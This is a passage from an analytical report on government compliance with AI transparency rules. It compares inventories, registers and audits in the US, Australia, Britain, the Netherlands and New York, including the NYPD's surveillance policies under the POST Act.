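They also found gaps in longer inventories. Customs and Border Protection had a website and six privacy impact assessments about its facial recognition service for travelers, but the service did not appear in its parent department's inventory. Since the agency had described the tool publicly, a misunderstanding of the rule or poor coordination seems more likely than concealment. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from only three of its offices. Another office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020, though the order's exemption for research may have covered some of them.

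Lawrence and colleagues concluded that agencies lacked the expertise, leadership and staff to comply, and that vague rules made matters worse. The counts are consistent with limited capacity, since large agencies did better than agencies overall. But large agencies are also more likely to have AI to report, and the researchers acknowledged that agencies may have seen little reason to obey an order that a president had signed in his last weeks in office.

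At least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. The publicity may have prompted some of them. If so, the count improved compliance, and a later count would overstate the effect of the rule alone.

### The Stanford white paper of January 2025

A second Stanford team found much better compliance two years later, but it measured different requirements and did not count inventories. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, counted how many agencies had named a chief AI officer and how many had published a compliance plan, which explains how the agency will follow the federal AI rules.

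By 20 October 2024, 55 agencies had published either a plan (42) or a written determination that they had no AI covered by the rules (13). That was 64% of the 86 agencies the researchers counted after grouping all agencies under their parent agencies. Among the 35 largest agencies, 30 (86%) had published one of the two documents, but only 22 (63%) had met the September deadline.

The results for chief AI officers varied even more. Thirty-three of the 35 large agencies had publicly named one, but only 80 of all 266 agencies had. Wang and colleagues think the number of appointments was probably much higher, because agencies could report an appointment to OMB without posting it online.

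The white paper contrasts the 86% with an earlier finding by Lawrence and colleagues that only 12% of agencies had published a different required document, a plan for regulating AI. This comparison exaggerates the improvement. The 12% was 5 of 41 agencies, on a list that included independent regulators of various sizes, while the 86% covers only the largest agencies. The 64% figure is probably a fairer comparison, and it is still a large improvement. The newer rules were also clearer about who had to publish, and they let agencies without AI say so.

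Of the 42 compliance plans, 31 described a process for collecting AI uses from across the agency, and 23 explained how the agency would make its AI inventory comprehensive. These were intentions, which an agency might not carry out. Wang and colleagues also interviewed chief AI officers and concluded that short deadlines and a narrow focus on compliance risked encouraging "compliance theater", which is close to the ceremonial compliance that Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts.

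### Australia's missing list of agencies

Australia requires each covered agency to publish only one transparency statement, due by 28 February 2025, which should make its rule easier to study. But Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) report in *AI Transparency in Practice* that when they began their research in August 2025, they could find no central collection of statements and no list of the agencies that had to publish one.

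The researchers obtained a list of 224 federal entities from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information. Three entries were headings rather than separate bodies, and others, such as the Attorney-General as an individual officeholder, had no website of their own. The researchers could match 198 entries to websites. The policy did not bind all of these bodies, because it only encourages corporate Commonwealth entities to publish and exempts the defense portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

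The team then searched for statements in two ways. Their code ran Google searches across Australian government websites. It extracted the text of 29 statements at first and produced 110 links after some refinement. The team also searched each body's website, first with software and then by hand, and found 101 links. They consider the second search more reliable because it matched each statement to a particular body.

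That October, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) published early results in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*. They reported 101 statements among 224 agencies, "a compliance rate of around 45%", but noted that some of the 224 did not have to publish and that others might share a statement. They also reported that only 29 statements were easy to identify. That number partly reflects the limits of their software, which could miss statements in PDF files or on pages that load their content gradually. Their broader point that statements are hard to find is better supported, because they also checked by hand and saw very few statements linked from a site-wide menu, which the government's standard recommends.

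The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) responded to the article. In November 2025, it gave the researchers a list of 92 entities. The researchers understood these to be all the entities the DTA considered bound by the rules, and understood the DTA to be saying that all 92 had complied.

The list contained errors. One of the 92 was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it. Five others were parliamentary bodies, which the researchers think the policy does not cover because they are not part of the executive. Even if every agency had been compliant in November, not all of them would have met the deadline. The statement from the Australian National Audit Office, the government's auditor, had a recorded publication date of 21 July 2025, almost five months late.

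The DTA's list also included 11 entities that were missing from the researchers' data. Ten of these, including the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, were not on the information commissioner's list, so the team had never looked for their statements. The eleventh was the Bureau of Meteorology, whose statement the team had searched for but not found. They suspect the statement was on a test version of the bureau's new website at the time.

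After these corrections, the researchers had 110 statements. From the bodies for which they had found no statement, they removed those that were clearly exempt and some that another body's statement might cover, which left 30 that were "potentially" bound. They also found statements from 23 bodies that the DTA had not listed, and they thought the policy probably bound most of these bodies.

The policy may well not bind all 30, which include the Reserve Bank of Australia, the National Gallery and the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the country's disability support scheme. According to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*, the policy encouraged the disability agency to publish but did not require it to. Weatherall and colleagues are more confident about others, such as the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, but they present the 30 as possible breaches,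 not proven ones.

### Five more ways to calculate the Australian rate

*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is a study led by the national science agency CSIRO. The researchers set out to cover all non-corporate government entities outside defense and intelligence. They compiled a list of 174 from official directories and removed one because of a restructuring. In November 2025, they found transparency statements for 101 of the remaining 173 and none for the other 72.

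Both teams found 101 statements, but this is a coincidence, since they used different lists and searched three months apart. Pan and colleagues' search was narrower in some ways, because they relied on each website's own search function where it had one and accepted only documents with a title such as "AI Transparency Statement". Their list of 173 bodies is also almost twice as long as the DTA's, although both lists were meant to contain the bodies that the policy binds. Some of the extra entries may be small offices or boards that share a department's statement. It is also unclear how Pan and colleagues applied the exemptions, because they excluded the defense portfolio but discuss a statement from the Department of Veterans' Affairs, which belongs to it.

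A third list, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* from ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University, tracks 126 agencies and downloads their statements every day. By June 2026, it showed 112 with a published statement, three without one and 11 exempt. The tracker began on 11 November 2025, so it has no record of the first nine months and cannot show which agencies met the original deadline, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*.

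The table puts the main calculations together.

| Calculation | Rate | Assumption about who should have published |
|---|---|---|
| 92 of 92 | 100% | The DTA's list is correct and complete |
| 92 of 122 | 75% | The DTA's 92, plus all 30 bodies without a statement |
| 86 of 116 | 74% | As above, minus the closed agency and the five parliamentary bodies |
| 110 of 140 | 79% | Every body with a statement in the final data, plus all 30 |
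| 101 of 173 | 58% | Every body on Pan and colleagues' list |
| 101 of 224 | 45% | Every entry on the information commissioner's list |
| 112 of 115 | 97% | Every non-exempt agency on ANU Cybernetics' list, by June 2026 |

None of these rates is definitive. The 100% can't be exactly right, because it includes an agency that no longer exists. It is also somewhat circular, because the researchers received the 92 names as a list of entities with published statements. An agency bound by the requirement but never contacted by the DTA would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

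The 75% figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts 30 uncertain cases as failures. If only ten of the 30 were bound by the rule, the rate would be 92 of 102, or 90%. The 45% figure is the least useful measure of compliance, because its denominator includes defense and intelligence bodies, corporations and headings. It is better as a rough measure of how much of the federal government had published anything a determined outsider could find.

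It seems most plausible that between 75% and 100% of agencies required to publish a statement had done so by late 2025. That range assumes Weatherall and colleagues identified nearly all the bodies that might be covered, and it would be too high if many of the 72 on Pan and colleagues' list had to publish. Weatherall and colleagues came to a similar final conclusion, that many of the required agencies had published a statement but "very likely, not all", which is considerably milder than the headline of their October article.

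Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list with links, and the Digital Transformation Agency has since provided one on its *Australian Government AI transparency statements* page, last updated on 26 March 2026. Readers no longer need to search dozens of websites. But the page lists only the entities that have published statements, so it doesn't show how many are required to.

### What the Australian statements contain

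One member of Weatherall's team read all 110 statements. Fourteen agencies reported that they used no AI, and the reader could not tell whether another five used any. The eSafety Commissioner's office, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions, which could describe current practice or a future plan. The remaining 91 agencies were using AI.

Nineteen of the 110 statements repeated or paraphrased the government standard's wording about effects on the public. In a typical example, the Treasury wrote that none of its AI deals directly with people, or has a significant effect on them, without human intervention. A reader can't tell from this whether the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, whether AI affects people only slightly, or whether it affects them a great deal with an official checking the results.

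The researchers attribute this to the standard, which combines three separate questions in one sentence. An agency can technically comply by copying that sentence, which the researchers call "literal compliance." They recommend that agencies answer each question separately.

Another 14 statements did not mention human oversight, which the researchers treat as a breach of the standard. Seven of these, or 8% of the 91, came from agencies that were using AI. The other seven are less worrying because those agencies had no AI to oversee. Eleven statements did not mention the appointment of an official accountable for AI, as the policy requires, and eight of those agencies were using AI. They may have appointed someone and told only the DTA.

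Some agencies wrote much better statements than others. IP Australia, which registers trademarks, described a fully automated tool that checks trademarks and deals directly with the public. The standard does not require agencies to describe individual uses, but Weatherall and colleagues found these descriptions the most useful part of any statement. The Australian Federal Police wrote only that it was exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean anything from cleaning up audio to making predictions about suspects.

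Pan and colleagues sorted 2,923 sentences from their 101 statements into ten categories. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations, and 92% mentioned monitoring. Only 74% addressed the impact on the public, and 41% defined AI.

Pan and colleagues' result on monitoring appears to contradict Weatherall and colleagues, who found that "very few" statements set out how the agency monitored or evaluated its AI. The difference probably comes from the coding rules. Pan and colleagues counted a category as covered if the theme appeared anywhere in the text, so one sentence about oversight was enough, whereas Weatherall and colleagues looked for an actual process. Both results can be true, and together they suggest that most agencies mention monitoring without explaining how they do it. The 92% figure alone would greatly overstate how informative the statements are.

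The missing definitions affect what an agency counts as AI. The Australian Taxation Office says it does not treat rules-based analytics as AI. Pan and colleagues point out that an analyst can use data to derive a rule, such as a threshold for selecting tax returns, and then program it as a fixed instruction. The finished system does not count as AI under such a definition, even though it may carry over errors from the data. An agency could therefore leave the system out of its statement, and the statement would still be accurate.

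The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but hard to read. The median reading level was about 14th grade, or two years of college, according to a standard formula based on sentence and word length. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, score each statement on four features of plain language from the government's style manual. The average score was 1.55 out of 4. All the statements passed the test for inclusive language, but none passed the test for simple words.

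These language scores deserve less weight than the other results. The researchers checked the model against one human expert on only ten documents, and the agreement was good but not perfect. The test for simple words was also strict, since it flagged words like "assess" and "prepare". Fifty other documents from the same government websites averaged 1.84, so the transparency statements were only slightly worse than ordinary official prose.

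### Britain's growing register

The British ATRS records are easier to count because the government publishes them in one place, but it is much harder to say how many there should be.

In March 2024, a month after the government made the standard mandatory for departments, the register held seven records, according to Computer Weekly. The same article cited a National Audit Office survey in which eight of 32 organizations said they always or usually complied. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that no government department had registered a tool since the mandate began.

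Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, conceded to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent", according to *How is AI being used in UK government* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm also mentions two records published during 2024, which presumably came from other public bodies or from the weeks before the mandate.

The total then rose quickly. The Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines public spending, published *Use of AI in Government* (2025) in March. *UK Parliament Warns Government Risks Falling Behind on AI Adoption* (Werner, 2025) gives the number of records at the time of the report as 33. But another Computer Weekly article had already put the total at 47 that February, so the committee's figure was probably out of date when it reported.

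In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* page gives "over 70" for the same month. The latest total, from Tesseract's research project *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, is 136 records from 73 public bodies. The project collected every record from the government's website.

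| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| February 2025 | 47 | Computer Weekly |
| March 2025 (probably an older figure) | 33 | Public Accounts Committee, as Werner reports it |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| May 2025 | Over 70 | Government Digital Service |
| End of 2025 or later | 125 | Officials' account of the rollout |
| By August 2026 | 136 | Tesseract |

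In a parliamentary answer on 28 November 2025, which appears on Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) page, the minister Ian Murray put the total number of published records at "over 36". This was true, but the actual total was far higher. The May announcement mentioned 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local government, so someone may have added these together and mistaken the sum for the total.

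Most of the growth came after the Guardian's article, but officials had been working through departments in phases since March 2024, and the department told the newspaper at the time that a number of records were "due to be published shortly". The publicity may have sped up work already under way, but the totals can't show by how much.

The register can also grow without compliance improving, because some of its records are voluntary. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for departments and for arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public, but only recommended for the rest of the public sector. The 10 devolved and local records in the May announcement, more than a quarter of the 36 recent ones, were therefore voluntary. Some of the 136 must be voluntary too, including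 one from Camden Council in London for a tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent.

The average public body in Tesseract's collection has fewer than two records. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the benefits system, has six, tied for the most. Those six might cover all of the department's tools within scope or only a small fraction of them. The total also weights every record equally, so the Met Office's record for its weather-forecasting supercomputer counts as much as one for a tool that decides who automatically gets help with energy bills.

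### What a missing document can mean

When researchers do not find an agency's document, the agency may have broken the rule. It may also have no tools within scope, or an exemption may apply. A parent department's document may cover the agency, as many small US agencies assumed theirs did. Or the researchers may have missed a document that exists, as happened with Australia's Bureau of Meteorology.

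In 2022, Lawrence and colleagues found no inventory for 168 US agencies. Twenty-three agencies known to use AI failed their stricter test, but one of these, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, was not among the 168 because it had published a return stating that it had no uses to report. That leaves about 22 agencies, or 13% of the 168, with documented AI use and no inventory. The researchers had no independent evidence of whether the other 146 used AI. The number of breaches could therefore have been anywhere from roughly 22 to 168, or lower if some of the 22 had only exempt uses.

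A researcher can narrow this range by looking for evidence of AI at the agencies without documents, but that search takes far more work than counting web pages. ACUS needed a large team to survey 142 agencies, partly because someone had to decide whether each system used machine learning. The results also go out of date quickly as agencies buy new tools.

Governments could remove much of the uncertainty with little effort by publishing a list of covered bodies and requiring those with nothing to disclose to say so. Lawrence and colleagues recommended that the US rules specify who must comply and how to interpret a missing response. OMB's guidance for the 2025 inventories now requires an agency with no AI to post a notice, which makes it harder to excuse publishing nothing. Similarly, 14 Australian agencies reported in their statements that they used no AI. Such a statement can still be wrong,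 as HUD's was, but it is public and can be checked.

Each record in the British register covers a tool, not an agency, so neither step would show whether a department that has published some records should have published more.

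## Government auditors' checks of AI inventories and registers

Government auditors can ask a department which tools it left out of a register, and the department will usually have to answer. They can also read internal files, question staff and see entries withheld from the public. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024), for example, describes its audit powers as "unique and special". Auditors could therefore, in principle, measure how many of a department's tools the register includes, which is not possible through web searches.

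Government auditors have seldom checked independently whether agencies disclose all the algorithmic tools they use. US federal auditors mostly checked whether agencies had filled in their own AI inventories properly. Dutch auditors asked agencies to report their systems but did not verify the answers, and Australia's information commissioner used only public sources.

### The US federal inventories

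GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the baseline audit of the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. The auditors worked from April 2022 to December 2023 and left out the Defense Department, which GAO had recently covered in other reports.

Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, and three reported none. About 200 of the uses were in operation. Five of the 20 inventories gave the required information for every use, and the other 15 were incomplete or inaccurate. Some did not give a tool's stage of development. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

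The auditors compared each inventory with the fields required by the government's 2021 instructions. They read both the public inventories and the versions agencies had sent to OMB, ran electronic tests for errors such as duplicate entries, and met with officials. An outsider could have found blank fields, but would have had trouble getting an agency to admit that an entry was not AI.

As GAO describes these checks, they could catch an entry that lacked information or did not belong, but not a tool that the agency had never listed. If an agency had listed three of its 30 tools and filled in every field, its inventory would have counted among the five good ones. Lawrence and colleagues had already found well-publicized tools missing from inventories. The Small Business Administration's inspector general caught one such omission in 2026, the fraud detection pilot, but only at that one agency.

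GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Its status list, which has no notes dated after August 2024, shows four as closed and 31 as open. In 15 of the recommendations, GAO told an agency to complete and correct its inventory, and all 15 remained open. The four closed recommendations concern other duties, such as a Transportation Department plan for regulating AI.

| Agency's response to the inventory recommendation | Agencies |
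|---|---|
| Sent a newer inventory, which the auditors found incomplete | 2 (Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs) |
| Sent a newer inventory that followed an earlier year's instructions | 1 (Transportation) |
| Reported an update but did not supply the inventory | 1 (Environmental Protection Agency) |
| Described plans or work under way | 9 |
| Gave no update | 2 (Health and Human Services, Labor) |

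The table probably makes the agencies look worse than they were. GAO did not publish its report until December 2023, so Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had little chance to act on it in the 2023 inventories they sent. Some agencies were waiting for new instructions from OMB. Seven of the nine agencies with plans gave completion dates between September 2024 and January 2025, after the last status note.

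The list therefore can't show whether the 2024 and 2025 inventories fixed the problems. Das and colleagues' comparison of those two years suggests that some problems remained, because some agencies dropped required answers while others added them.

### New York City's tool reports

New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, has audited AI governance in the New York City and state governments. His office's 2023 audit of the city covered January 2019 to November 2022 and examined a sample of agencies, including the police, education and buildings departments. The auditors found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023).

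New York City agencies already had to report some of their algorithmic tools every year. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation manages this reporting under Local Law 35 and publishes the results. Its *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024) covers the fourth round.

But the auditors found "no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive, a news outlet on city government. An agency could report a tool exactly as the law required while its staff had no rules for using it. The agency's conduct is then almost impossible to test, because the agency has made no public commitments to check it against.

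Officials at the Buildings Department told the auditors that the department had no AI policies because it did not use AI. However, The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that the department let inspectors in its facade safety program use AI tools to identify defects, in addition to any required hands-on inspection. The department did not require inspectors to disclose whether they had used these tools. If it had reported no AI use, the report could have been accurate about its own staff and still left out AI that helped determine which defects inspectors found.

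In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office rated all three of the 2023 recommendations as partially implemented: adopting a unified AI framework, identifying gaps in policy, and putting policies in place to fill them. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city had developed definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and started a process for assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools. Smart Cities Dive reports that disagreement about the definition of AI persisted, so even agencies that reported honestly could differ in what they reported.

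The city replied that its March 2026 report included a record number of tools. That list could still be incomplete, so the reply does not contradict the comptroller.

The City Council has also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and create a process for public complaints. Its analyses could reduce the city's reliance on self-reporting. The office was due by June 2026. By early September, the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing more about the office's work.

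### New York State's first inventory

The comptroller's April 2025 audit covered four state agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. Their uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). The auditors found that agencies relied on a brief state policy without clear guidance or enforcement mechanisms, and that the state had no inventory of the systems in use, as *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports.

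The auditors also expected that the state's first inventory, which it was about to compile, would not identify "all AI use cases", partly because agencies' staff had received no training in recognizing AI.

*New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou 2026), published by the news site New York Focus, found that the prediction was right. The state's inventory, published on 30 December 2025, listed 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. It omitted the facial recognition that the motor vehicles department had used since 2010 to detect fraud, even though that department was one of the four audited. The director of the state's technology office told legislators that he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be".

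Agencies can lawfully leave some tools out of the inventory. It covers only AI that directly affects the public, and agencies can ask to withhold tools for privacy or safety reasons. The technology office has not disclosed how many tools it withheld on those grounds or how many agencies submitted anything, so outsiders cannot tell which omissions are lawful. The office also warned that nobody had independently validated the entries.

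The state responded to the audit by updating its AI policy in March 2025, as the audit neared publication, and later giving agencies more documentation and training. But a June 2026 revision requires agencies to assess their tools' risks largely on their own. Some agencies, including the Labor Department, previously had to do this with the technology office. The second inventory, due on 30 December 2026, will give a first indication of whether the training helped.

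### The Dutch algorithm register

Only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch government organizations reported to auditors were in the public algorithm register, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The auditors asked 70 organizations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the previous five years. All 70 responded, reporting 433 systems, of which 22 were in the register.

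The 5% is not a compliance rate, because not every system had to be in the register. National policy called for all "impactful" systems to be there by the end of 2025, more than a year after the audit, and the EU's duty to register high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. The 433 systems also included 167 ongoing experiments and 141 systems that organizations had already ended, according to the full report in Dutch, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

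The share depends heavily on which systems are included in the denominator. The auditors did not report how many of the 22 registered systems were in each group below, so the table shows the highest possible share for each group, assuming it contained all 22.

| Systems counted | Number | Highest possible share in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All reported systems | 433 | 5% (exact) |
| In use or being tested | 287 | 8% |
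| Direct effect on citizens or businesses, including ended systems | 140 | 16% |
| In use | 120 | 18% |
| High-risk, in use or being tested | 30 | 73% |

The figures show that the register gave a poor picture of how much AI the government was using. They are much weaker evidence about how well it covered high-risk systems, which matter most to the public, because the register could have contained most of those systems or none.

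The count of 30 high-risk systems is also doubtful, because organizations classified their own systems. The auditors noted that organizations had an incentive to choose a lower category, since high-risk systems would have to meet strict requirements under the AI Act. Three organizations classified their fingerprint-comparison systems differently, as minimal, limited and high risk. This may have been legitimate, because the Act classifies a system by its purpose. Ministries later gave priority to registering high-risk systems, so a lower classification could also delay disclosure.

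The auditors contacted organizations that left fields blank, but they did not check whether the lists were correct or complete. One organization told them that the software it bought increasingly contained AI and that it could realistically acquire AI systems without knowing. The true total may therefore have been higher than 433.

The Netherlands Court of Audit had examined algorithms much more closely two years earlier. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that six of the nine organizations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. A register entry would probably not reveal this. An audit this detailed could also compare how an agency runs a system with how it describes the system in public, but it takes far more work per system than a questionnaire.

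The register has grown since the 2024 study. The interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), reports that it grew 48%, from 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 to 1,000 by September. The total includes entries from local governments, so it does not show how much of the gap in central government closed.

Ministries made uneven progress in registering algorithms. The economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) counted 19 registered algorithms across ten bodies. One agency accounted for ten of these, while five bodies, including the central department and the national statistics office, had none. The infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat) planned to publish all its impactful algorithms by 2026, after the date set by national policy.

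The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025) disclosed that the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and no high-risk ones. Such totals are rarely published, and they are useful because anyone can compare them with the number of entries in the register. This total is accurate only if the tax authority classified its algorithms correctly.

In the September letter, the state secretary decided not to make registration a legal duty for now. But he asked the central government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register's entries, which would provide the verification that the 2024 study lacked.

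### Automated decisions in Australia

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined an older disclosure duty, separate from the AI transparency statements. Under Australia's freedom of information law, agencies must publish "operational information", which includes the rules and practices they follow when making decisions that affect the public. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (January 2026) treats the use of automated decision-making as part of this information. Automated decision-making covers anything from a simple benefit calculator to machine learning.

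In October 2025, the reviewers searched the websites of 23 agencies that legislation authorizes to automate decisions. They checked whether a member of the public could find out through fairly simple searches if an agency was automating decisions. They did not ask the agencies themselves. If an agency did not disclose any automation, the reviewers looked for outside evidence such as news articles and independent reports.

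Of the 23 agencies, four disclosed that they automated decisions: the tax office, the health department, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and Services Australia, which delivers welfare payments. Nine mentioned automated decision-making without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decision-making.

IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* presented a headline figure of 17%, calculated by dividing the four agencies by all 23, as the share of Australian government agencies that disclose their use of automated decisions. This is misleading because an agency with legal authority to automate decisions might not be using that authority, and would then have nothing to disclose.

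The disclosure rate is better measured among agencies that actually automate decisions. The text of the review mentions two agencies that likely do so but had not disclosed it, while the agency-by-agency results show outside evidence for three. Adding those three to the four that disclosed gives at least seven agencies, so at most 57% of those automating decisions had disclosed it. If all 23 agencies automated decisions, the rate would be 17%.

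A rough estimate within that range is a disclosure rate of 50%. The search for outside evidence found three of the four agencies that had disclosed their use, or 75%. If it also found 75% of the undisclosed users, the three it found would imply a true number of four, making eight users in total, half of which had disclosed. These numbers are far too small to support a firm conclusion. The search also probably worked better for agencies that were already open, in which case the true rate would be lower than 50%.

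The reviewers could have reduced this uncertainty considerably by asking the 23 agencies what the search had missed. Searching as a member of the public would is a sensible way to judge whether information is easy to find, but they could have done that first and then asked the agencies.

An agency can be open about its use of AI without disclosing other automation. One regulator, for example, had stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The reviewers found nothing on its website about automated decisions, but an official document explaining the relevant legislation showed that its online portal calculated fees automatically. The regulator's statement could still be true, because a calculator that follows fixed rules need not be AI.

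It is also unclear how many of the agencies that made no disclosure broke the law. The OAIC acknowledged that its guidelines did not tell agencies to disclose automated decisions, and it promised to add that instruction. The draft guidelines draw on the review's recommendations, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*.

### Different criteria and uncertain effects

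These reviews produced low percentages, but the percentages measure different things.

| Review | Evidence | Criterion | Compliance test it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories, 2023 | Public and internal inventories, officials' answers | Does each entry contain the required information? | Content |
| New York City, 2023 and 2026 | Policies and practices, including at a sample of agencies | Does the city govern its use of AI effectively? | None directly, though the follow-up criticized coverage |
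| Dutch central government, 2024 | Unverified questionnaires from 70 organizations, 11 interviews | Is each reported system in the register? | Coverage |
| Australian agencies, 2025 | Public websites and outside sources | Can the public find out whether an agency automates decisions? | Content and coverage, by agency |

The fact that 25% of US inventories were complete does not show that American agencies were more open than Dutch ones, because the two audits used different criteria. An agency with three well-described tools in its inventory would do well by GAO's criterion, but it would do badly in the Dutch count if it had also abandoned 20 experiments without registering them.

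A stronger audit would start from records that the agency did not create for disclosure, such as its contracts and software licenses. The auditors would pick a random sample, decide which tools the disclosure rules covered, look for them in the register, and inspect a few in operation. This would cost more than reading an inventory, but a sample of 50 tools could reveal more about the register's coverage than a check of every published field.

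There is little evidence that repeated audits have improved compliance, partly because auditors have rarely measured the same thing twice. New York City's auditors have come closest to doing so, and the city's record after three years is mixed. The comptroller's recommendations were about governance in general, so even full implementation would not have shown that agencies were disclosing more of their tools.

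The growth of the Dutch register is more encouraging, but the audit was only one of several pressures to register. Since the register began in 2022, members of parliament had passed motions demanding faster registration, and ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. The AI Act had also clarified which uses counted as risky. Without a comparable group of organizations that faced the other pressures but no audit, nobody can tell how many of the 325 new entries the audit prompted.

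Auditors also depend on agencies to act on their advice. GAO recommended that the White House's science office publish a list of the agencies that had to follow an earlier memorandum on regulating AI. The list would have supplied one of the denominators that researchers had to guess when calculating compliance rates. The office disagreed with the recommendation and had not sent GAO an update by July 2024.

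## Audits of police and city surveillance technology laws

Auditors of AI inventories have mostly checked what agencies published, but New York City's POST Act requires an annual audit of how the police use their surveillance tools. The inspector general for the NYPD, whose office is part of the city's Department of Investigation, must assess whether that use matches the published use policies, describe any known or reasonably suspected violations, and publish any recommendations for revising the policies.

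This should make the NYPD an unusually good source of evidence about conduct, which outsiders can hardly test. But the inspector general's first two reports dealt mostly with the documents, and only later ones compared a few tools with their policies in detail. San Francisco's auditors counted the tools that had no policy, which is equally rare, although the count is harder to interpret than it looks.

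### The first New York report, November 2022

The NYPD met the POST Act's filing requirements. It posted 36 draft policies on 11 January 2021, the last permitted day, and the final versions on 11 April, after the comment period. Each policy had at least some text under each of the ten required headings. The inspector general concluded in the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) that the NYPD had "largely complied" with the act's limited requirements.

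The public comments had little visible effect. The NYPD received 7,819 comments and classified 7,392 as potential spam. It told the inspector general that the rest, about 430, were identical copies of a template from two advocacy groups. Three NYPD attorneys reviewed the comments, and no outside body took part.

Commenters pointed out that "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", which appeared in the drafts of at least two policies, had no standard definition. The NYPD removed the terms instead of defining them. This was lawful because the act does not require a policy to mention AI, but it probably left readers worse off, since the final versions contained less information about how the tools worked than the drafts did.

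The inspector general went through the policy on license plate readers section by section. It described the technology clearly and gave enough detail about security measures and prohibited uses. Other sections were much weaker:

- The policy gave a five-year retention period for plate data. It also stated that retention depended on the type of "case investigation record" and could last anywhere from one year to forever, without explaining which rule applied when.
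- The NYPD could share data with other government agencies and private contractors, but the policy named none of them. Nor did it make clear what safeguards applied to these outside bodies, although the act requires that information.
- Staff received "command level training", with no details about what the training covered or how often it took place.
- The section on internal audits did not explain what the NYPD checked, or how it identified and dealt with breaches.

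Many of the other policies shared much of their text almost word for word. The inspector general decided that auditing the NYPD's conduct against such general wording was not feasible, and published recommendations instead. Auditors can find violations only when a policy sets specific limits. If a policy lets officers keep data for anywhere from a year to forever, an auditor cannot show that they kept it too long.

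The inspector general reviewed the complaints that the Department of Investigation received in 2021 and found none that alleged a violation of a use policy. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of good conduct, because residents rarely see how the police handle surveillance data and would have had the same trouble as the auditors in deciding what the policies prohibited.

Facial recognition posed a separate problem, because the NYPD did not hold all the records an auditor would need. Its Facial Identification Section searched through a portal belonging to a federal drug enforcement program. The software compared a "probe" image, such as a picture of an unidentified suspect, with photos from arrests in New York and New Jersey. The NYPD kept each request, the original and altered probe images, and the possible matches it sent to investigators. The drug program held the details of each search,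 including how likely it was that the probe and each possible match showed the same person.

The NYPD told the inspector general that it could audit these searches, but it had no policy for doing so. The section also had human reviewers compare the faces, but the process was not in any written policy. By contrast, a northern California intelligence center's policy with the same federal program set retention standards and called for periodic audits.

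### The dispute over grouped policies

The most serious disagreement in the 2022 report was about how many policies the NYPD had to write. The NYPD had grouped related technologies and issued one policy for each group. It cited operational considerations and a lack of time. It also argued that many of the tools had the same function and that the act did not require an inventory of every technology. The inspector general thought the most logical reading of the act required a separate policy for each surveillance technology.

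Grouping also weakened the 90-day notice rule for new tools. If the NYPD could place a new product in an existing group, it could start using the product immediately, without notifying the public or the City Council.

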